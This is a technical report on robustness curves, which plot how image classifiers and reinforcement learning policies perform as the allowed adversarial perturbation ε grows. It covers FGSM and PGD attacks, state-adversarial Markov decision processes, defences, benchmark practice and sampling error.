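# Robustness curves for reinforcement learning policies: from image classification to reward and success rate under increasing perturbation

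## Adversarial perturbations, classifiers and reinforcement learning policies

A robustness curve plots a trained model's performance against epsilon (ε), the limit on how much an attacker may change the model's input. Researchers developed the plot to compare image classifiers, with accuracy on the vertical axis. They now also draw it for reinforcement learning policies, which are trained programs that choose one action after another, for example to play a video game or control a simulated robot. For these policies, the vertical axis shows reward or the share of attempts that succeed. Most of the vocabulary comes from the work on images, so this section starts there.

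### Adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network mislabel a picture it had classified correctly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. They called the altered picture an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. In one of their figures, AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, labels a column of these altered pictures "ostrich".

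The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour under attack.

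*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks around any given input. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n pixels whose weights have average magnitude m. An attacker can raise the score by ε·m·n by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight. This shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε, and an ordinary photograph has many thousands of pixels.

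### Norms, and ε on the pixel scale

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

If a picture has only two pixels, with values 100 and 200, adding 3 to the first and subtracting 4 from the second is a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 4 and ℓ2 size √(9 + 16) = 5. With a limit of ε = 4, this perturbation is allowed under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ limit allows every picture whose first pixel lies between 96 and 104 and whose second lies between 196 and 204, which is a square around the original. The ℓ2 limit allows only a disc of radius 4 inside that square. With d pixels, the corners of the ℓ∞ region are at a straight-line distance of ε√d from the centre, so when d is large,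 the same ε allows much larger changes under the ℓ∞ norm than under the ℓ2 norm.

The value of ε also depends on the units. Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many programs divide these values by 255 before passing them to the network, so a limit of 8 steps on this scale may be written as ε = 8, ε = 8/255 or ε ≈ 0.031. The average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues measured for AlexNet, about 0.0065, is less than two steps. A demonstration by Goodfellow and colleagues on the network GoogLeNet used a different conversion, in which one step corresponded to ε = 0.007 rather than the 0.0039 that division by 255 would give.

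### FGSM and PGD

The attacker searches the region that ε allows for the input on which the model does worst. Attackers usually guide this search with the loss L(θ, x, y), which training reduces. The loss is high when a network with weights θ assigns low probability to the correct label y for input x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases.

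The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Each pixel moves by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the gradient at the two-pixel picture is (0.5, −2) and ε = 4, the result is (104, 196). Under an ℓ2 limit, the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length 4. The pixels then change by about +0.97 and −3.88, so most of the change goes to the pixel with the larger gradient. In practice the attacker also clips the result to the valid range, since no pixel can exceed 255.

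FGSM is exact for a linear model and an approximation for anything else. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that its inventors designed it to be fast, not to find the smallest or most damaging change. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produced error rates of around 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for every ε from 2 to 32. Increasing ε sixteenfold made little difference, probably because a linear approximation around the original image is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

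Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection limits each pixel's total change to ε. With α = 2 and ε = 4, the two-pixel picture might go from (100, 200) to (102, 198) and then to (104, 196). A third step in the same direction would reach (106, 194), and the projection would return it to (104, 196). But if the gradient for the first pixel changes sign after the first step, the second step leads to (100, 196), which FGSM with the same ε cannot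 reach from (100, 200).

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input either, but Mądry and colleagues found experimental evidence that it comes close. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

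### White-box and black-box access

Both methods need the gradient, so the attacker must have the network's weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Attacks between these two are gray-box.

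An attacker without access to the model's internals can still attack it, but more slowly. The attacker can estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns, or compute a perturbation on a substitute model, which often works on the target too. Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples also fool networks with a different design or different training images. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case.

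### Policies, episodes and return

A classifier makes one prediction per input, whereas a reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly in an environment. At time t, the environment is in state sₜ and the agent takes action aₜ. The agent then receives a reward rₜ, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The policy π maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities π(a | s) over actions. In the deep reinforcement learning considered here, π is a neural network. Some algorithms train it directly, while others, such as deep Q-networks (DQN), train a network to estimate the future reward of each action and then pick the action with the highest estimate.

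An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a finished game, a crash or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. In the Atari game Pong, the agent gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and the game ends when one side reaches 21, so the return lies between −21 and +21. Theoretical work usually multiplies the reward at time t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. Experimental plots more often show the plain sum, averaged over episodes.

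In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM to trained policies for four Atari games. A game frame has no correct label, so they treated the policy's most heavily weighted action as correct and raised the loss on it. DQN outputs a single choice, which would give a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they first converted its action-value estimates into probabilities. In many cases, perturbations with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the average return by half or more. This limit is about a quarter of one step on the 8-bit scale, too small for an 8-bit image to record. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game did less damage but still lowered the return substantially for most games, even when that policy had been trained with a different algorithm.

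### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds an attacker to this model and calls the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state s, the attacker can choose a false observation from a permitted set B(s), typically all those within distance ε of s under a chosen norm. One time step then runs as follows:

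1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker, who sees s, picks an observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The policy sees only ŝ and draws its action from π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from s, as if the attacker had done nothing.

Perturbing an agent's observations does not change the true state of the environment. For example, an error in a satellite navigation reading does not move the car, and altered pixels do not move the ball in Pong. Any loss of return therefore comes from the agent's own poor choice of action, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) observe in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. The model excludes attacks on the physics of the environment, such as a change in friction or mass, which have a separate theory.

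The attacker's aim is to minimise the expected return of a fixed policy, which researchers call the victim policy. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the attacker as a function h that maps each true state to a false one, and the aim as

minimise over h: E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ], with aₜ drawn from π(· | h(sₜ)) and ‖h(s) − s‖ ≤ ε for every s.

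For a fixed policy this problem has a definite answer. The worst-case value V(s), meaning the expected return from state s under the strongest attacker, satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where R is the reward for the move from s to s′. The false observation ŝ appears only inside π, and the transition and the reward use the true s. In a small environment one can solve the equation by repeated substitution. In a large one nobody can do so exactly.

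The V(s′) on the right-hand side distinguishes this problem from attacking a classifier. FGSM and PGD, as Huang and colleagues and many others apply them, push the policy away from its preferred action at each step, regardless of where the next state leads. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a small grid in which the only route to the worst outcome passes through a square where the victim's best action is also the one the attacker needs. An attack that changes the victim's action there blocks that route, so the victim gets more return than in the true worst case. Attackers trained with reinforcement learning can plan for such routes.

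A policy that performs well without an attacker can still fail under attack. Zhang and colleagues describe a three-state environment in which the optimal policy earns nothing once an attacker mixes up the states it observes, while a random policy still earns some reward because it ignores its observations. This vulnerability can occur even without a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) solves a grid world exactly, using a table instead of a network. An attacker who shifted the observed position by one cell could still steer the agent into a trap repeatedly.

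The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues also proves an upper bound on the loss of value. The largest loss over all states is at most α times the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities at a true state and at a permitted false one, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R| and the distance runs from 0 to 1. For γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest absolute reward. No policy can lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below about 0.01. The bound does give a reason to train policies whose actions change little when the observation changes.

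### Families of defence

Adversarial training trains a network on attacked inputs so that it learns to minimise the loss at the worst permitted input. In an early test on MNIST by Goodfellow and colleagues, it cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that applying it directly to policies made training unstable in many environments or helped little against strong attacks.

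Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the policy's output at s differs from its output at the most disruptive observation in B(s). The trained policy needs no more computation to run than an ordinary one, which Venkatesh and colleagues consider regularisation's advantage over methods that search for the worst case at every decision.

Input preprocessing cleans the observation before it reaches the network, without changing the network itself. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) describes a software library whose preprocessing methods include rounding each value to 4 bits and averaging the last three observations.

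Randomised smoothing adds random noise, usually Gaussian, to each input. A smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label across many noisy copies of the input. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), a smoothed policy acts on the noisy observation. Because the noise distribution is known, one can prove that performance stays above some level for every attack within ε, but smoothing lowers accuracy, according to NIST.

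## Robustness curves for image classifiers

### The curve and the critical epsilon

Take a classifier f, a norm, and a test set of N images x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N. The height of the robustness curve at ε is the share of these images that f still classifies correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε:

A(ε) = (1/N) · #{ i : f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

Here # means "the number of". At ε = 0 the attacker cannot change the image, so A(0) is the clean accuracy. Raising ε only adds to the perturbations the attacker can use, so the curve never rises.

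Each image has a critical epsilon, the smallest perturbation limit at which an attacker can get it misclassified:

εᵢ* = min ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ yᵢ

If the classifier gets an image wrong without any attack, its critical epsilon is 0. An image survives at ε exactly when its critical epsilon is larger than ε, so the curve can also be written as

A(ε) = share of test images with εᵢ* > ε.

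Statisticians call this kind of curve a survival function. In a medical study, it gives the share of patients still alive after a given time. Here, ε corresponds to time and misclassification to death. The N critical epsilons determine the whole curve, so plotting it requires no further attacks.

Suppose a test set has five images with critical epsilons of 0, 1, 2, 2 and 5, in units of 1/255. The classifier gets the first image wrong even without a perturbation.

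| ε (in 1/255) | Images with a larger critical epsilon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The curve is a step function that drops at each critical epsilon and is flat in between. The drop at ε = 2 is twice as large as the others because two images fail there. The area under the curve is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 2, which is also the mean of the five critical epsilons, (0 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 5)/5. The area always equals this mean because each image adds a strip of height 1/N and length εᵢ* to it.

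An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation adds nothing to the area under the robustness curve, so ordinary errors lower the area just as weak robustness does. For this reason, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against comparing areas between models that differ in clean accuracy.

### Where the curves came from

The idea of a robustness curve predates the term. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recommended a "security evaluation curve", which plots a system's performance against the strength of an attack. Strength could be the size of a perturbation or the number of corrupted examples an attacker adds to the training data. They plotted one such curve for the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which had to recognise 28 kinds of object. A defence that rejected unusual-looking inputs helped against small perturbations but not larger ones, and it lowered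 accuracy somewhat when there was no attack.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (February 2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommended the plot mainly as a way to catch faulty experiments. If accuracy ever rises with ε, the attack is probably flawed. The horizontal axis should extend until accuracy reaches zero, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one from another class. Even an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, lets the attacker turn every image into the same solid grey picture. The classifier gives that picture a single label, so its accuracy at ε = 0.5 cannot exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

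Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer gave robustness curves their present name and a formal definition in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (August 2019). They proposed the curves as a replacement for "point-wise" measures, which give accuracy at one chosen ε. They plotted the error, 1 − A(ε), so their curves rise where the curves in this report fall. They also defined a margin curve, which shows how many images change predicted label within ε, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The margin curve starts at zero for every classifier, so it leaves clean accuracy out of the comparison.

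The main question was how much the curve depends on the norm. For a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. Suppose a classifier has two pixels with weights 3 and 4, and a picture scores 35 above the threshold between two classes. Lowering both pixels by 5 reduces the score by 3 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 35, so the critical epsilon under the ℓ∞ norm is 5. Under the ℓ2 norm, the smallest change that reaches the threshold lowers the pixels by 4.2 and 5.6, which has length 7. The ratio of 5 to 7 depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every picture, and the ℓ2 curve is the ℓ∞ curve stretched by a factor of 7/5.

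For other classifiers, the norm can change the curve's shape as well. Göpfert and colleagues placed all test points at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabolic decision boundary, the line between the two predicted classes. Under the ℓ2 norm, every point fails at ε = 1, so the curve has a single jump. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the same points lie at different distances from the boundary, so the curve changes in several steps.

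They also point out that robustness at some ε under the ℓ∞ norm guarantees robustness at the same ε under the ℓ2 norm, because the ℓ∞ region contains the ℓ2 region. This guarantee has little practical use. A common ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 0.5, but no classifier can be meaningfully accurate at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, because a perturbation of that size can turn any image into the same grey picture.

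Four months later, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, drew such curves on a large scale. Their study, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, covered 16 models, two of them undefended, and 15 attacks, counting three attacks twice because they ran them both with and without access to the target's weights. Besides robustness curves, they plotted accuracy against the attacker's effort, measured in iterations or in queries to the model, with ε fixed at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. This second plot can distinguish defences with the same worst-case accuracy, such as two that both fall to zero, one after 10 iterations and the other after 100.

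Attacks such as PGD must be given a value of ε before they start, so computing a robustness curve naively requires a separate run for every point. Dong and colleagues instead searched for the critical epsilon of each image by repeated halving. Suppose it lies between 0 and 16, in units of 1/255. If the attack succeeds at 8 and fails at 4, the value lies between 4 and 8. Two more trials narrow it to an interval of length 1, so the search takes four runs instead of sixteen. The method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε also succeeds at every larger one. This holds for a perfect attack but can fail for FGSM, whose single step may overshoot. For FGSM, Dong and colleagues therefore stepped along the ε axis before they began halving.

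They also reported attack success rates, which use a different denominator. The success rate of an untargeted attack, which aims at any wrong label, counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the five-image example at ε = 1, the attack succeeds on one of four such images, a rate of 25%, while accuracy is 60%. The two figures add up to 100% only if clean accuracy is perfect.

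Despite these proposals, most researchers kept reporting single values. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one perturbation limit, and five gave results for a handful. Only five covered the range thoroughly, and three of those studied randomised smoothing, which produces a guaranteed radius for each image, from which a curve can be drawn with almost no extra work.

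### Why a single ε can mislead

Comparing two defences at one ε shows which is more robust at that ε. The result carries over to other values only if the two curves do not cross, which cannot be determined from a single pair of accuracies. If crossings are common, a ranking at one ε is enough only for someone with a reason to care about that ε alone. The argument for curves therefore depends on how often they cross, and where.

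In theory, the robustness curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of perturbation limits with no value in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every value on one list and the second at every value on the other. In their construction, the data are points on a line, with one class to the left of −d and the other to the right of d. One classifier has its boundary at −d and the other at d. Each class is close to only one of the boundaries, so one can choose separately the perturbation size at which each classifier starts to fail. Reporting robustness at three or four values of ε therefore does not guarantee that the same classifier is more robust at other values.

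The curves of real models also cross. Risse and colleagues measured five small networks on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. The table shows accuracy, converted from their error rates. KW trains a network on a provable bound for the worst-case loss. Maximum margin regularisation (MMR) pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, and its UNIV variant does so for two norms at once.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
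|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| KW | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-UNIV | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four defences at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it goes from 5 points ahead of KW to 19 points behind. All three limits are in the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so an author could have picked any of them without readers questioning the choice.

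Dong and colleagues found that the robustness curves cross for two well-known defences, adversarial training with PGD and a variant of it called TRADES. Under white-box attack, TRADES had the higher accuracy at ε = 0.05 and the lower accuracy at 0.15. The curves also cross earlier in their other results, making at least two crossings. Without an attack, PGD training was more accurate, at 87.3% against 84.9%. At ε = 8/255, under an iterative attack nearly identical to PGD, TRADES was more accurate, at 56.8% against 48.3%.

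The second of these crossings is much less important than the first. A limit of 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the limit for which both models had been trained. Carlini and colleagues note that noise with an ℓ∞ size of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. Risse and colleagues judge the scale more exactly by measuring the distance between images of different classes. In the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images they examined, the closest such pair is 0.27 apart under the ℓ∞ norm. The image halfway between the two is within 0.135 of both, so no classifier can be robust on both images at limits of 0.135 or more.

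The smallest of these distances is 0.88 for MNIST and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs, so a limit of 0.3 is reasonable for MNIST but too large for the traffic signs.

Rankings can also change with the norm. Among the models Risse and colleagues tested, one trained with MMR for ℓ2 perturbations was more robust than MMR-UNIV at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 limit of 0.1. Both limits are typical in the literature.

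Judging defences at a single ε can also favour training methods that move the decision boundary just beyond that distance from the images, with little gain further out. Two of the curves that Risse and colleagues drew, for MNIST and for a similar set of clothing pictures, change slope at about ε = 0.1, the limit used in training. They regard this as a possible sign of overfitting to the limit. The evidence is only suggestive, but measuring accuracy only at ε = 0.1 could not have revealed the change in slope.

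### RobustBench and the case for a fixed limit

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the best-known leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks models by accuracy at fixed perturbation limits. These are ℓ∞ = 8/255 or ℓ2 = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ = 4/255 on ImageNet. The paper describes more than 120 evaluations.

Their main concern is that many published accuracies are wrong because the attack was too weak. One defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that RobustBench runs on every model, reduced it to 18.5%, and more restarts of one of the four reduced it to 7.4%. Errors this large exceed most of the differences that crossings produce, so one carefully measured point can be more useful than a complete curve from weak attacks. Croce and colleagues make a related complaint about the study by Dong and colleagues,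 which left out some of the best attacks and defences and in a few cases suggested more robustness than the original papers had reported.

AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one GPU to evaluate a single CIFAR-10 network at a single ε. Each further point on the curve needs another run, so a ten-point curve could take days per model.

Croce and colleagues adopt perturbation limits from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Their leaderboards use the kinds of perturbation the models were trained for. A common limit also prevents authors from choosing the ε that favours their own method, which removes part of the problem that Risse and colleagues describe.

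The argument about labels sets an upper limit on sensible values of ε, but the curves still cross below that limit, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the limit to smaller values. If a perturbation of 8/255 leaves the true label unchanged, so does one of 1/255, where the order of the defences in the table above is different. A curve up to 8/255 would therefore fit the argument just as well as a single point. The objections about reliability and computation are harder to answer, because answering them requires an attack that is about as strong as AutoAttack and produces the whole curve with a similar amount of computation.

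### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Minimum-norm attacks are the current candidate for computing robustness curves. Unlike PGD, which needs ε set in advance, a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Running the attack once on each image gives the size of the perturbation found for that image, and sorting these sizes gives the complete curve.

The distance the attack finds is an upper bound on the critical epsilon. A perturbation of that size works, but the attack may have missed a smaller one. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a better attack can only lower it.

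An attack can only overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so several attacks can be combined by keeping the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Suppose one attack finds distances of 3 and 6 for two images, and another finds 5 and 4. Each attack has a mean of 4.5, but together they give 3 and 4, with a mean of 3.5. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended taking the worst case separately for each image.

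In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They assembled seven minimum-norm attacks, including a version of PGD that shrinks its permitted region after each success and expands it after each failure. They ran the attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each. Besides ℓ2 and ℓ∞, they used the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values change.

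Running every attack from many starting points takes a lot of computation, so a search procedure selects a combination of attacks that takes less. Computation is measured in queries, where each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one. The procedure starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack improves the combined result most per added query, until it reaches a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The selection was made on 17 of the models and tested on the other 13.

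The score is the area that an attack removes from under the robustness curve, as a percentage of the area that the full collection of attacks removes. With 12,000 queries, the selected ensembles averaged 98.9% on the test models under the ℓ1 norm and 99.6% under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Because the score is relative to the full collection, it does not measure the distance to the true curve, which is unknown.

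In a more informative comparison, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and joined the points to get a curve. By this measure, their largest ensemble equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. In the most striking case, an ImageNet model kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 limit of 3, but only 15.5% under the ensemble. At the single ℓ∞ limits that RobustBench uses, however, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 percentage points on average, and the ensemble matched it on only 5 of 13 models. Computing the whole curve with the ensemble therefore takes about as much computation as a demanding evaluation at one point, and is only slightly less accurate at that point.

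The same study gives the broadest evidence so far that rankings depend on ε. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under AutoAttack at each of ten limits. Across those limits, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. These figures probably overstate the instability among similar defences at realistic limits, because the range includes limits well beyond the usual ones and the models had been trained for different norms.

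Scionis and colleagues also rank models by the area under their curves, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the group's best result on each image. One ImageNet model came first at the standard ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, with 54.1% accuracy, but only fourth by area. At 4/255, it correctly classified just one more image out of 1,000 than the model that came first by area. They report seeing only one pair of models under ℓ∞ whose order reversed beyond the standard limit, which would support RobustBench's use of a single limit to rank models. That is hard to reconcile with this model's fourth place, because without later reversals, the three models ranked above it by area would have to be well ahead of it at small perturbations.

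More queries can only lower a curve, so a researcher can often stop early. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries per image is already below an established defence's 12,000-query curve at every ε, further attacks on the new defence cannot reverse that result. If the new curve is above the old one or crosses it, the researcher has to continue, because the new defence's apparent advantage may only be due to the smaller number of queries.

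All the attacks in the collection follow gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients, or has steps without a usable gradient, can still get a curve that is much too high. In principle, adding black-box attacks could fix this fairly simply, because the method uses only the distance found for each image, and these attacks can supply that too.

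## Reward and success-rate curves for policies

### The ideal curves

Take a fixed victim policy π, and write an attacker as a function h from true to false states, as Qiaoben and colleagues do. Let H(ε) be the set of attackers that stay within ε in every state. The ideal reward curve is the lowest expected return that any attacker in the set can cause:

J(ε) = min over h in H(ε) of E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ], with aₜ drawn from π(· | h(sₜ))

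At ε = 0 the set contains only the attacker that changes nothing, so J(0) is the clean performance. The ideal success-rate curve S(ε) has the same definition, except that an episode scores 1 if the policy completes the task and 0 otherwise.

Neither curve can rise as ε increases, for the same reason that a classifier's curve cannot. If ε₁ < ε₂, every attacker in H(ε₁) also belongs to H(ε₂). The minimum over a set cannot exceed the minimum over any of its subsets, so J(ε₂) ≤ J(ε₁) and S(ε₂) ≤ S(ε₁).

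The attack that minimises return may differ from the one that minimises success. Suppose that at ε = 0.01 an attacker can make a robot fall, which gives a return of 0. At ε = 0.02 it can also make the robot wander for so long that energy penalties bring the return to −10, although the robot reaches its goal. An attacker that minimises return will switch to the second attack, so the return falls from 0 to −10 while the success rate rises from 0 to 1. The success rate measured under such an attacker can therefore rise with ε, even if the attacker always finds the lowest possible return.

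### Measured curves and sampling error

A measured curve can rise as ε increases because of the particular attack used or the limited number of episodes. FGSM can overshoot at a larger ε, and an attacker trained separately for each ε may train badly at one of them. An attack found at ε = 0.01 is still allowed at ε = 0.02, so the evaluator can compensate for a weak attack at 0.02 by running both and keeping whichever gives the lower return. The evaluator should then measure the chosen attack on new episodes, since the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low.

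If a policy succeeds with probability p, its measured success rate over n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 20 episodes and a success rate of 0.5, this is √(0.25/20) ≈ 0.11, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.72. The difference between two such measured rates has a standard error of 0.16. For the difference between success rates of 0.45 and 0.55 to equal two standard errors, each point on the curve needs about 200 episodes.

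The standard error formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near 0 or 1. If a policy succeeds in 20 out of 20 episodes, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a policy with a true success rate of 0.86 would also succeed in all 20 about one time in twenty.

The standard error of an average return is the standard deviation between episodes divided by √n, where n is the number of episodes. Qiaoben and colleagues tested a policy trained with the A2C algorithm on the Atari game Qbert. It averaged 13,564 points without noise and 14,394 with random noise, with standard deviations of 1,717 and 1,086. They describe running five episodes per Atari result, so the difference of 830 points has a standard error of about 910, and chance could easily explain it.

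In *IMAP*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a policy for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, that had been regularised for robustness. Its average return rose from 4,292 to 4,986 under random noise. With 300 episodes and standard deviations of 384 and 452, the difference is about 20 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Random noise is not chosen to minimise return, and a policy that is not optimal can happen to do better with it. The ideal curve for this policy still falls, because five trained attackers reduced its return to about 2,700 at the same ε.

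Studies differ widely in how many episodes they run. Huang and colleagues averaged over ten episodes per point, and Mohan and colleagues used 120, in three sets of 40. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 1,000 for each attack. At a success rate of 0.5, these sample sizes would give standard errors of 0.16, 0.05 and 0.016.

None of this covers variation between training runs. Training the same algorithm again from a different random start produces a different policy, possibly with a different curve. Huang and colleagues trained five policies for each game and algorithm and kept at most three, all of which scored within 80% of the maximum, so their plots describe training runs that went well.

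### From single inputs to episodes

A classifier is tested on the same images at every ε, so an evaluator can find each image's critical epsilon separately. But a policy's later observations depend on its earlier actions. Suppose an attack at ε = 0.02 makes a simulated car steer left at the third step. From the fourth step on, the camera shows the road from a different position, so perturbations computed for the original drive no longer match the camera images.

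The evaluator therefore has to rerun the policy in its environment for each ε, with the attacker computing new perturbations during each run. Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence at only five values of ε, which took 115,200 episodes. If the attacker is itself a trained policy, the evaluator also has to train it, usually once for each victim.

Errors also accumulate over an episode, which does not happen in image classification. Suppose an attack flips 1% of a policy's decisions, independently of one another, and any wrong decision ends the episode in failure. The policy then completes 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of episodes that are 100 decisions long and almost none that are 1,000 decisions long, whereas a classifier with the same error rate is 99% accurate. In many tasks, though, a wrong decision does not end the episode. A walking robot, for example, can recover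 from a stumble. The success rate therefore depends on how easily the policy can recover from errors in that task, as well as on how often the attack changes an action.

Some policies also have a memory. A false observation that enters it can affect later actions even after the attacker has stopped.

The third difference is the floor, the lowest return the task allows. Accuracy and success rate cannot go below zero, but many returns can. The strongest attacks that Qiaoben and colleagues tried lowered the return of a DQN policy for Pong from 20.5 to −21, the floor for that game, and the return of a Space Invaders policy from 509 to 0. The return for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, fell from 4,491 to −30 because the attack made it move in the wrong direction. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, no attack brought the average return below 112.

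Percentage drops in return are misleading when a game's lowest possible return is negative. Pong returns range from −21 to 21, so a policy whose return drops from 21 to 10.5 has lost 50% of its return but only a quarter of the full range, and it still wins comfortably. A 50% drop therefore means different things in different games, which affects the comparison across games by Huang and colleagues.

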